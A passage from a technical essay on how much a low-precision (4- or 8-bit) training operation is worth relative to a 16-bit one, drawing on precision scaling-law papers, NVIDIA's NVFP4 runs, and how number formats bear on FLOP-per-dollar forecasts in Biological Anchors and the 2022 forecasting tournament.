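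NVFP4 may not have made that run much faster. The latest edition of the *Performance Summary* lists Ultra's speed only in MXFP8, but it gives both formats for Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model with the same NVFP4 recipe. Switching Super from MXFP8 to NVFP4 raised its speed by 2% on the GB200 and 4% on the GB300. With NVFP4, the GB300 ran at only 6% of its FP4 peak. In an earlier edition, NVFP4 was 11% slower than MXFP8 on the B200, although the two runs also divided the work among GPUs differently.

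Part of the explanation may be that a mixture-of-experts model splits its work into many small matrices. Panferov and colleagues found that for small matrices on the B200, the time spent on conversion cancelled out the time saved by faster multiplication. The parts that stay in higher precision limit the gain further.

The first training results for Rubin also show a smaller gain over the GB300 than the increase in peak FP4 speed would suggest. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that Rubin was between 1.4 and 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 across the seven MLPerf Training tests. Rubin's peak speed is 1.6 times the GB300's in BF16, 2.3 times in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 Rubin GPUs finished in 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes.

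## Experiments on how much a low-precision operation is worth

A faster low-precision run saves money only if its model is as good as one trained at higher precision. To compare formats, we need to know how many more operations the low-precision run takes to reach the same loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token of a text. If a 4-bit run needs 1.25 times as many operations as a 16-bit run to reach the same loss, each of its operations is worth 0.8 of a 16-bit one.

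Recent experiments imply that an 8-bit operation is worth more than 0.9 of a 16-bit one. They imply a value of about 0.3 to 0.8 for a 4-bit operation, depending on the training method, model size and amount of training text.

### The first precision scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of larger ones. The usual form is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

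where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that remains however large both become, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are fitted constants.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits. They trained 465 models, most of them with 30 million to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens and in 3 to 16 bits. They varied the precision of the weights, of the activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and of the stored results that attention uses. Lowering any one of these raised the loss in much the same way as removing parameters, and the effects multiplied. With all three at P bits, the formula is

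N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N_eff is the effective parameter count, the size of a full-precision model that would perform equally well. The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding.

Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its bits, so training N parameters on D tokens at P bits takes (6/16) × N × D × P. At 16 bits, this is the usual six FLOP per parameter per token. For a given compute budget and amount of text, halving the bits allows a model twice as large, and the best precision maximises (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P. This expression doesn't depend on the budget, so the best precision is the same for small and large runs.

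"Scaling Laws for Precision" reports an optimum of 7 to 8 bits and predicts that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large for the same loss. Setting γ, the constant for how sensitive a model is to reduced precision, to about 3.9 reproduces both results. The optimum is then 7.4 bits, and matching the loss of a 16-bit model requires a model 3.6 times as large at 4 bits and 6.2 times as large at 3 bits.

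The best precision does change with compute if a developer fixes the model's size in advance, as companies do when they release a family of models in set sizes. Extra compute can then go only into more text or higher precision. More text brings diminishing returns, so the best precision rises with the logarithm of compute.

Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula's constants using integer formats, rounding numbers only in the forward pass. When they trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters in floating-point formats, the optimal precision stayed close to 7 or 8 bits, but the formula fitted less well at 4 bits. They call their trends suggestive rather than prescriptive.

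The experiments also showed that rounding a finished 16-bit model to fewer bits does more damage the more text the model was trained on, and past some point extra training makes the rounded model worse. Rounding does less damage to models trained in low precision. A company that plans to run its model in 4 bits may therefore benefit from training in low precision, even if the loss at the end of training is slightly higher.

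### A better method at 4 bits

Three months later, *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved the optimum to about 4 bits by changing the rounding method. It first applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads out the outliers so that the values roughly follow a bell curve. It then rounds them using the scale that minimises the error for that curve. In the backward pass, it ignores the corrections for values that rounding moved a long way, because they are unreliable.

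They trained models of 30 million to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter, and fitted a separate efficiency factor for each precision instead of assuming a curve. This table compares their factors with Kumar and colleagues' formula at γ = 3.9. All values are relative to 16 bits, and compute is proportional to the number of bits.

| Bits | Effective parameters, Kumar's formula | Per unit of cost | Effective parameters, QuEST | Per unit of cost |
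|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

With a factor of 0.70, a 4-bit model needs 10 / 0.70 = 14.3 billion parameters to reach the same loss as a 16-bit model with 10 billion parameters, if both are trained on the same trillion tokens. Training the 4-bit model takes 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, 43% more than the 6 × 10²² FLOP for the 16-bit model, so the average operation in the 4-bit run is worth 0.70 of a 16-bit one. If every operation in the 4-bit run cost a quarter as much as a 16-bit one, the run would cost 36% as much as the 16-bit run.

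QuEST would not deliver that saving, because its backward pass, which accounts for two thirds of the operations, stays in 16 bits. The average operation therefore takes 75% as much compute as a 16-bit one, and the whole run takes 7% more than the 16-bit run. The saving comes when people use the model. Panferov and colleagues were looking for the precision that gives the best model for a given amount of inference compute, on the assumption that training compute is plentiful. Their 4 bits and Kumar and colleagues' 7 to 8 bits are partly answers to different questions.

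Even within one method, how much an operation is worth depends on more than its number of bits. QuEST did slightly better with 4-bit integers than with FP4, probably because evenly spaced values fit a bell curve better once the method has clipped the extremes.

### Floating-point formats and a limit on data

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, tested Kumar and colleagues' formula on floating-point training and found that it fitted badly, especially for the narrowest formats. The team, most of it at the Chinese company Tencent, trained 366 models, nearly all with 41 million to 679 million parameters, on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. They replaced the effective parameter count with an extra term in the loss:

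extra loss = (D^β / N^α) × log₂ b / (γ (e + 0.5)^δ (m + 0.5)^ν)

Here e and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and b is the number of values that share a scale. The best splits under the formula are the ones chip makers already use, E2M1 for 4 bits and E4M3 for 8.

The amount of text, D, is in the penalty's numerator, so the penalty grows during training while the ordinary benefit of more text shrinks. Beyond a critical amount, more text makes the model worse. For a model with a billion parameters, Sun and colleagues put that amount at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they conclude from their formula that the best precision rises with compute, although it stays between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations.

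The FP4 limit would rule out most modern 4-bit training, and it is probably too strict. Even if the limit rose in proportion to model size, a model with 12 billion parameters would reach it at about 5 trillion tokens. NVIDIA has trained a model of that size in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, and its loss stayed close to that of an FP8 run. NVIDIA used smaller blocks and several techniques that Sun and colleagues did not. However, Sun and colleagues simulated the formats in software and rounded only one of the two inputs to each multiplication, which is less demanding than real 4-bit training. A tensor core needs both inputs in FP4 to run at its FP4 rate.

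### Error that may not shrink with scale

If rounding reduces a model's effective parameter count, a developer can always make up for it with a larger model. In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to training with both the forward and backward passes in MXFP4. In their scaling law, rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective number of tokens. Assuming that speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits, they calculated the model sizes and amounts of training data for which FP4 beats FP8 on the same budget. FP4 came out ahead for models with the size and training data of Llama 3 or Qwen2.5.

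Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same data. They refitted Castro and colleagues' published runs and added 375 of their own, with up to 0.9 billion parameters and 36 billion tokens. Their law has two more terms:

L = (A / (ρ_N N)^α + B / (ρ_D D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

The factors ρ_N and ρ_D reduce the effective parameters and tokens, as before, and γ is now another fitted exponent. The new terms, ε_f and ε_b, are errors from the forward and backward passes that stay the same regardless of model or dataset size. With these terms, the squared error of the law's loss predictions for the largest models in Castro and colleagues' data was one eleventh as large.

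The paper gives a small example of how such an error can arise. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.25, but the model can use only whole numbers. Training keeps a precise copy of the weight and rounds it at each step. While the rounded weight is 0, corrections raise the precise copy until it rounds to 1, and then a larger correction lowers it again. The rounded weight cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0 throughout training. The average squared error is 3/16, whereas leaving the weight at 0 would give 1/16.

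For NVFP4, Kim and colleagues found a parameter factor of 0.92, no loss of effective tokens and a constant error of about 0.023 with the better backward methods. For MXFP8, the parameter factor was 0.98 and the constant error about 0.002. In a 430-million-parameter model, using NVFP4 in both the forward and backward passes raised the loss from 3.245 to 3.280, and the constant error accounts for roughly two thirds of that increase.

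Their constants also give the number of extra operations a low-precision run needs to match BF16 if the developer enlarges the model and keeps the training text the same.

| Size of the BF16 run | Extra operations, MXFP8 | Extra operations, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 430 million parameters, 12.8 billion tokens | 3% | 27% |
| 910 million parameters, 29.9 billion tokens | 4% | 37% |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 9% | 130–160% |

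The premium grows because a large model has little loss left that more parameters can remove, so making up for another 0.023 takes far more compute. The last row extrapolates well beyond the experiments, and the ends of its range come from two fits to overlapping data.

The same mechanism makes the best precision rise with the compute budget. Kim and colleagues calculate that if NVFP4 ran three times as fast as BF16, and MXFP8 1.8 times as fast, developers should switch the forward pass from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at about 10²⁰ FLOP and both passes by about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The second threshold is about 300 times the compute of their largest run. NVIDIA evidently judged differently when it used NVFP4 for most of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a run of about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

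*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (Wang and Mahoney, 2026), a theory paper from the same month, gives some reason to doubt that the error is permanent. It covers stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original number. For example, 2.25 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, and it is rounded up to 3 a quarter of the time. Wang and Mahoney proved that low precision need not create an accuracy floor, provided the model and the training time grow together and the final model is an average of the weights over the whole run.

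The error still falls more slowly with compute than it does in exact arithmetic. With the settings used in the simulations, halving the error takes 64 times as much compute in exact arithmetic and 256 times as much when the forward and backward passes both round to a fixed number of bits. By this measure, a low-precision operation is worth less the larger the run. Adding bits in proportion to the logarithm of the model's width almost restores the rate of exact arithmetic.

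Wang and Mahoney studied a simple network in which only the last layer learns, and they used numbers with unlimited range, which FP4 lacks. Avoiding the error floor in their setup also depends on random rounding in both the forward and backward passes. In practice, developers of 4-bit methods round to the nearest value in the forward pass, because random rounding adds more error there than it removes. So the two papers don't contradict each other, and Kim and colleagues' constant error is more relevant to current methods.

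### NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run

All these laws are based mainly on models far smaller than the ones companies sell. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and the same model in FP8 for comparison. The NVFP4 run's loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 run's for most of training. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when NVIDIA lowered the learning rate (the size of each correction).

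The NVFP4 run kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16. It also used stochastic rounding for the gradients, a Hadamard transform in part of the backward pass, and weight scales that stay the same when the backward pass transposes the matrix. Removing any one of these raised the loss.

On benchmarks the two models were hard to tell apart.

| Average score | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 69.0 | 69.8 |
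| Mathematics | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Code | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Common sense | 77.3 | 76.8 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the lower score on code. If so, noise could also explain the higher multilingual score. Because the scores differ by two or three points in both directions, a single pair of runs probably can't show how a 1.5% gap in loss affects a model's abilities.

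In a smaller experiment in the same paper, NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in each of BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 than in BF16, and 2.5% higher in MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4, so by this measure an MXFP4 operation was worth 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation.

NVIDIA did not train the NVFP4 model long enough to match BF16's loss. If closing each percentage point of the gap takes another 36% more tokens, closing the remaining 1.5 points would take about 59% more, which makes an NVFP4 operation worth about 0.63 of a BF16 one. Diminishing returns would probably lower this value.

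Better methods have since narrowed the gap to BF16. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined techniques from several teams and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The gap fell to just under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, it fell from about 1.17% to 0.81%. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) used different techniques to reduce the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens.

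Short tests can be misleading. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. That should lower our confidence in scaling laws fitted to runs of 26 or 36 billion tokens. It also limits what we can learn from *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025), which reported accuracy comparable to BF16 for models of up to 13 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens.

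### Runs that fail

An exchange rate between low- and high-precision operations applies only if the low-precision run finishes. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens, even with their best method. A larger model can't make up for that divergence, so some layers have to stay in a wider format.

Training can also fail at 8 bits. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Anand and Su (2025) describe how they and their colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained nearly a thousand language models with block-scaled formats, in runs of 2 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training eventually became unstable with every combination of formats they tested, especially in larger models and longer runs.

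They traced much of the trouble to the weights of the normalisation layers, which cluster tightly around 1. An MXFP8 block takes its scale from the largest power of two that doesn't exceed its largest value. If a block holds 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97, that power is 0.5 and the largest number the block can represent is 0.875, so all three weights become 0.875. These errors push the corrections in a consistent direction and build up over thousands of steps.

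In a small test network that always failed at around step 5,100, switching everything to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. For the language models, Anand and Su report that training was stable when they either kept the activations in BF16 or rounded only in the forward pass. With 8-bit weights and BF16 activations, the models did about as well as models trained entirely in BF16.

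Both remedies lose much of the speed because the chip can't multiply at its 8-bit rate when one input is 16-bit. NVIDIA's recipe loses less because it rounds the inputs of the large matrix multiplications and keeps higher precision for the normalisation layers, which need little arithmetic. That difference may explain why NVIDIA's long runs succeeded.

### The value of a 4-bit operation

The experiments give the following values for one operation in a 4-bit run, where a 16-bit operation is worth 1. The last column shows how many times faster the 4-bit run must perform operations than a 16-bit run to reach the same loss in the same time.

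| Basis of the estimate | Size of the models | Value | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' formula, γ = 3.9 | mostly 30–220 million parameters | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| QuEST, 4-bit integers | 30–800 million parameters | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, NVFP4 | 430 million parameters | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, NVFP4 | 910 million parameters | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| NVIDIA's comparison with MXFP4 | 8 billion parameters | 0.63 | 1.6 |
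| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated | 10 billion parameters | 0.4 | 2.3–2.6 |

The first two rows come from runs that rounded only the forward pass, so their values are averages over the operations in a mixed-precision run. NVIDIA's model kept about 15% of its layers in BF16.

The choice of method made the largest difference among the small models, where the value of a low-precision operation more than doubled between Kumar and colleagues' work and QuEST. With a good method, model size and data matter more. The value seems to fall as models grow, though the only evidence from models above a billion parameters is one indirect estimate and one extrapolation.

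On the GB200, NVIDIA measured NVFP4 at 1.59 times the speed of BF16, which is almost exactly the break-even value for its 8-billion-parameter model. Judged by loss alone, NVFP4 would therefore save no time over BF16. MXFP8 ran at 1.32 times the speed of BF16 and has a break-even value below 1.1, so it would save about a fifth of the time. Judged by benchmarks instead, NVFP4 might keep its full speed advantage.

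NVIDIA found that developers can also remove much of the gap in loss by switching from NVFP4 to BF16 while the learning rate falls. In the 12-billion-parameter run, the learning rate fell over the last 20% of the tokens. Using BF16 for that whole phase would reduce a speed-up of 1.59 times to 1.42 times.

A plain FLOP count treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, while TPP, which weights each operation by its number of bits, treats it as a quarter of one. All the estimates for 4 bits lie between these two values. At 8 bits, Kim and colleagues' constants give a value of 0.91 to 0.97, which is far closer to the FLOP count's value of 1 than to TPP's 0.5.

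## Forecasts of FLOP per dollar: Biological Anchors and the 2022 forecasting tournament

Some forecasts of AI progress use price-performance as an input. The best known is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford them. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the model treats compute as a key bottleneck, and so uses FLOP as a proxy for progress towards transformative AI.

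In 2022, forecasters in a tournament predicted that a dollar would buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times as high and outside the forecasters' 90% interval. A change of number format probably didn't cause this gap, although it can easily produce one that large. A gaming card that was already on sale exceeded the forecast in plain FP32.

### How Biological Anchors uses FLOP per dollar

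For each future year, the model multiplies three quantities:

affordable compute = spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in 2020 and rises as researchers get the same result from fewer operations. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the product reaches the number of operations training requires. Cotra gave that requirement as a probability distribution, based on comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs during childhood. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a critique of the model, notes that the distribution gives real weight to values throughout the range from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

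For FLOP per dollar, Cotra started from the price of renting a V100, about $1 an hour, and assumed that training used a third of the chip's peak rate. With the tensor-core rate of 125 teraFLOP/s, this gives

125 × 10¹² × 3,600 × ⅓ / $1 = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

The model's figure for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which implies about 10¹⁷ for 2020. The V100's FP32 rate would give only 1.9 × 10¹⁶, so Cotra must have been counting 16-bit tensor-core operations. Her calculation also includes utilisation, so she was counting only useful operations.

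Cotra then assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so FLOP per dollar would grow 32% a year. This was faster than the trend from 2008 to 2018, when FLOP per dollar took three to four years to double, but slower than the older Moore's law trend. She gave the older trend some weight because it had lasted longer and continued through several changes in hardware. She also cited the A100's large improvement over the V100.

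Cotra estimated that specialising chips for deep learning would bring a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years (quoted in Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). A factor of three would come from spending less of a chip's cost on moving data, and a factor of two from replacing 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit.

The 8-bit factor noticeably changes the growth rate. If prices halve every 2.5 years, FLOP per dollar grows 16-fold in a decade. If a factor of two comes from the format, the remaining eightfold growth is a doubling every 3.3 years, which is within the range for 2008 to 2018. Cotra didn't derive her rate this way, but one format change would be enough to raise the slower trend to her rate for ten years. Keeping up her rate after that would require another source of growth.

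Chip makers did deliver the factor of two, but only in peak rates. Training sped up by far less.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra published an update to her forecast. Her new figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 9.5 times the old one. She gave three reasons:

| Reason | Factor |
|---|---|
| The A100, released just after her report, did more per dollar than the V100 | 2–3 |
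| Large companies pay less than the rental price she had used | 2–3 |
| Utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half | 1.5 |

Multiplying the midpoints gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4, almost exactly the size of the revision. None of the revision comes from a narrower format, because the A100's rate is 2.5 times the V100's with both measured in FP16 on tensor cores. The discount and the utilisation are corrections to the starting point, and the A100 was already on sale by the end of 2020. The whole revision therefore shifted the level of the forecast, and Cotra kept the halving time of 2.5 years.

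She had warned that she considered the hardware forecasts the most likely of her report's numerical estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not read the industry's technical forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

### The tournament's question

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks. Among other things, it asked them to forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one gigaFLOP/s on "a widely-used processor" by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and told them to use the chip's retail price at release.

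The question does not specify a number format. This mattered little for gaming cards, whose makers usually advertise the FP32 rate, but a lot for data-centre chips. It will matter more when the 2030 forecasts are judged. Rubin's peak rate is 269 times as high in FP4 as in FP32, so the price of a gigaFLOP/s could differ by that factor depending on which rate the judges choose.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. It discusses AI benchmarks, hydrogen prices and carbon capture, but not the price of computing. Hadshar's comparison with Epoch AI's estimate is therefore the main check on the tournament's forecast of that price.

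To compare the forecast with Cotra's, Hadshar had to convert a price per gigaFLOP/s into total operations per dollar. This takes an assumed lifetime:

FLOP per dollar = 10⁹ × lifetime in seconds / price of one gigaFLOP/s

If a chip lasts three years, or 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, the tournament's figure of 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar corresponds to a price of 13.5 cents per gigaFLOP/s. If it lasts one year, the price is 4.5 cents. Forecasters can therefore appear to disagree about technology when they only disagree about how long chips last.

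### Whether the number format caused the miss

This table uses dense peak rates, approximate launch prices and a three-year lifetime. The RTX 3080 and RTX 4090 are NVIDIA gaming cards from 2020 and 2022.

| Chip and format | TeraFLOP/s | Price | FLOP per dollar | Relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP32 | 67 | $30,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 |
| H100, FP16 | 989 | $30,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 |
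| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | $30,000 | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.9 |
| RTX 3080, FP32 | 29.8 | $699 | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 |
| RTX 4090, FP32 | 82.6 | $1,599 | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | 7.0 |

The forecast was too optimistic if the H100's performance is measured in FP32 and far too pessimistic if it is measured in FP16. Someone who looked only at data-centre chips could reasonably attribute the forecast's whole error to the choice of number format.

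The gaming cards rule that out, because the question was about the lowest price and both cards beat the forecast several times over in FP32, the least favourable format anyone would use for them. The RTX 3080 had been out for two years, and the RTX 4090 went on sale on 12 October 2022, while forecasters could still update their answers until 31 October.

The last column depends on using the same lifetime for the chips and the forecast. If both lifetimes were one year, the RTX 4090's lead would shrink to 2.3-fold. It would disappear only at a lifetime of about five months, which is unrealistically short for a GPU.

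Gaming cards have little memory, the RTX 4090 has no fast link to other GPUs, and NVIDIA's licence bars most data-centre use. These are good reasons to leave the cards' prices out of Cotra's model, but the cards still count against the forecast because the question covered any widely used processor.

### Old data and retail prices

The forecasters' own notes suggest that faulty data is a simpler explanation. Hadshar quotes a team in which five of eight members had used such data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question cited, so they predicted future prices worse than those "already achieved". In its summary, the team attributed the widely different forecasts for 2024 entirely to the source data.

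The last entry in a table of historical computing prices collected by AI Impacts, a research group, is from October 2017. By then, the price of a gigaFLOP/s had been falling roughly tenfold every five years. Anyone who mistook that entry for the current price in 2022 would have missed five years of progress. The table also mixes number formats, since its early entries include the Cray X-MP, a 64-bit supercomputer from the 1980s.

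Even data from 2017 should have led to a better forecast. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, later updated) put the November 2017 price at between $0.03 and $3 per gigaFLOP/s, for single or double precision (32 or 64 bits). Over a three-year lifetime, $0.03 per gigaFLOP/s gives 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 4.5 times the tournament's forecast for seven years later. But a forecaster who started near the middle of that hundredfold range would have predicted far too low a figure. So the measurement convention may have contributed to the error after all, through vague starting data rather than the move to 16-bit tensor cores.

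Newer data did exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, published in 2022, merged a dataset of 223 GPUs with another of 413.

The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that, across the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. On the price question, predicting no change from an up-to-date starting price would have beaten the median forecast.

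Retail pricing explains part of the difference between the tournament's forecast and Cotra's, but not the tournament's error. Cotra's forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is 5.4 times the tournament's. Hadshar attributes most of this gap to large companies paying prices two to three times lower than retail, which leaves a factor of 1.8 to 2.7. The remaining gap is wider when measured in peak operations, because Cotra counted only the half of a chip's peak that she expected a training run to use. Her forecast was equivalent to about 7.6 × 10¹⁸ peak FLOP per dollar.

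The RTX 4090's $1,599 was a retail price, so forecasters didn't need to know about bulk discounts to get the answer right.

### Useful operations per rental dollar

Hadshar concluded that both forecasts were already wrong by 2023 and that Cotra's would necessarily prove more accurate, because Epoch AI's estimate was higher than both. This is true for peak operations per dollar of hardware. But Cotra's model depends on useful operations per dollar spent on training, and by that measure the two forecasts are about equally wrong.

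DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in late 2024 cost $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so each dollar bought 6.2 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP, close to the tournament's forecast of 7 × 10¹⁷. A large company that paid a half or a third of that hourly rate would have got 1.2 to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per dollar. For such a company, the tournament's forecast was roughly two to three times too low, and Cotra's was two to three times too high.

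The tournament's forecast came close on this measure by luck. Its forecasters were estimating the retail price of a chip, not the cost of a training run, and their error about chip prices happened to offset the other costs and idle time they had no reason to consider.

Cotra's figure looks better if we assume a company buys new chips and count only their price. At the $37,000 implied by Epoch AI's data, a GB200 running at half its BF16 peak for three years does 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Including the costs of electricity, networking and buildings would lower that number.

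Rental prices also change for reasons other than technology. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that providers pushed for H100 leases of three to five years at over $4 an hour in 2023, and at $2.85 or more a year later. By Cotra's method, with half the BF16 peak, this price drop raises useful FLOP per dollar from about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ to 6.2 × 10¹⁷. The 40% gain in one year, from the same chip in the same format, exceeds the 32% Cotra expected from all hardware progress.

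### Growth after the starting year

The two forecasts differ more in their growth rates than in their starting points. The tournament's medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost per FLOP halves every 4.1 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. From 2025 to 2050, FLOP per dollar would grow 1,024-fold at Cotra's rate and 69-fold at the tournament's, a 15-fold difference.

Here the unit did matter. Hadshar attributes the short-run difference to gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, which Cotra included but which were irrelevant to the question the forecasters answered. If all of Cotra's sixfold one-time gain came after 2025, it would account for a factor of six out of the 15, leaving a factor of 2.5. The move to 8 bits alone would account for a factor of two. Hadshar attributes the longer-run difference to disagreement over whether new technologies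 such as optical computing will cut prices.

Some forecasters doubted that operations per second would remain the right measure. One team suggested that the rate might stop rising while memory improved, and that people might switch to something like an "effective FLOP rate". Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and links between chips, is close to this idea.

Later price data don't show which halving time was better, because the answer depends on whether one includes the one-time jump from FP16 hardware and tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit price-performance grew 41% a year, doubling every two years, which is faster than Cotra expected. Without the jump, it grew roughly 16% a year, doubling every 4.7 years, which is slower than the tournament's forecasters expected. The lower rate may be the better guide for forecasts to 2050, unless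 another jump of that size occurs.

Using the tournament's medians in Cotra's model moves the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar attributes most of the change to slower growth in price-performance and in spending. The lower starting value for FLOP per dollar has a much smaller effect. Under Cotra's assumptions, hardware, spending and algorithms together initially double affordable compute roughly every nine to eleven months, so a twofold error in the FLOP as a unit moves the date by less than a year.

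### Crox's review

In 2025, John Crox compared what had happened since 2020 with the assumptions of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Biological Anchors, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. In February 2026, Scott Alexander also applied Crox's results to Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

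It reports that Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and FLOP per dollar. Their large error was in algorithmic progress.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column. Over five years, the algorithmic error compounds to a factor of 65 and the compute error to a factor of less than four. Part of the compute error arises because both models ignored the length of training runs. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) in 2030.

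The verdict on FLOP per dollar is about its growth rate. Cotra's estimate of the level in 2020 was well off, as her own revision shows. But effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew so fast that even a 9.5-fold error in the level equals only about one year of progress. Confusing FP16 with FP8 would introduce an error equal to three or four months of progress.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of image classifiers, in which the operations needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three and a half years, reasoning that narrow tasks are easier to optimise than general ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that progress was faster on frontier models than on AlexNet's task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

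### Counting a lower-precision format twice

The threefold figure for algorithms is disputed, partly because of number formats. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, excluding the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That is about 30% a year, the rate Cotra and Davidson assumed. The essay attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data, methods for handling longer texts, and the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs as models get larger.

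A forecaster predicting when a given ability will arrive should also count better data, so this doesn't justify Cotra's date. The essay's author also admits having no experience training language models. Still, the breakdown matters because a forecaster can count some improvements twice.

In the essay's example, a developer buys chips with fast hardware for a narrower format. Its engineers adapt the training method so that the model's performance barely drops, and the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3. The developer may count this as algorithmic progress, since the engineers did real work. But the same chips have already raised a data series that tracks peak FLOP per dollar.

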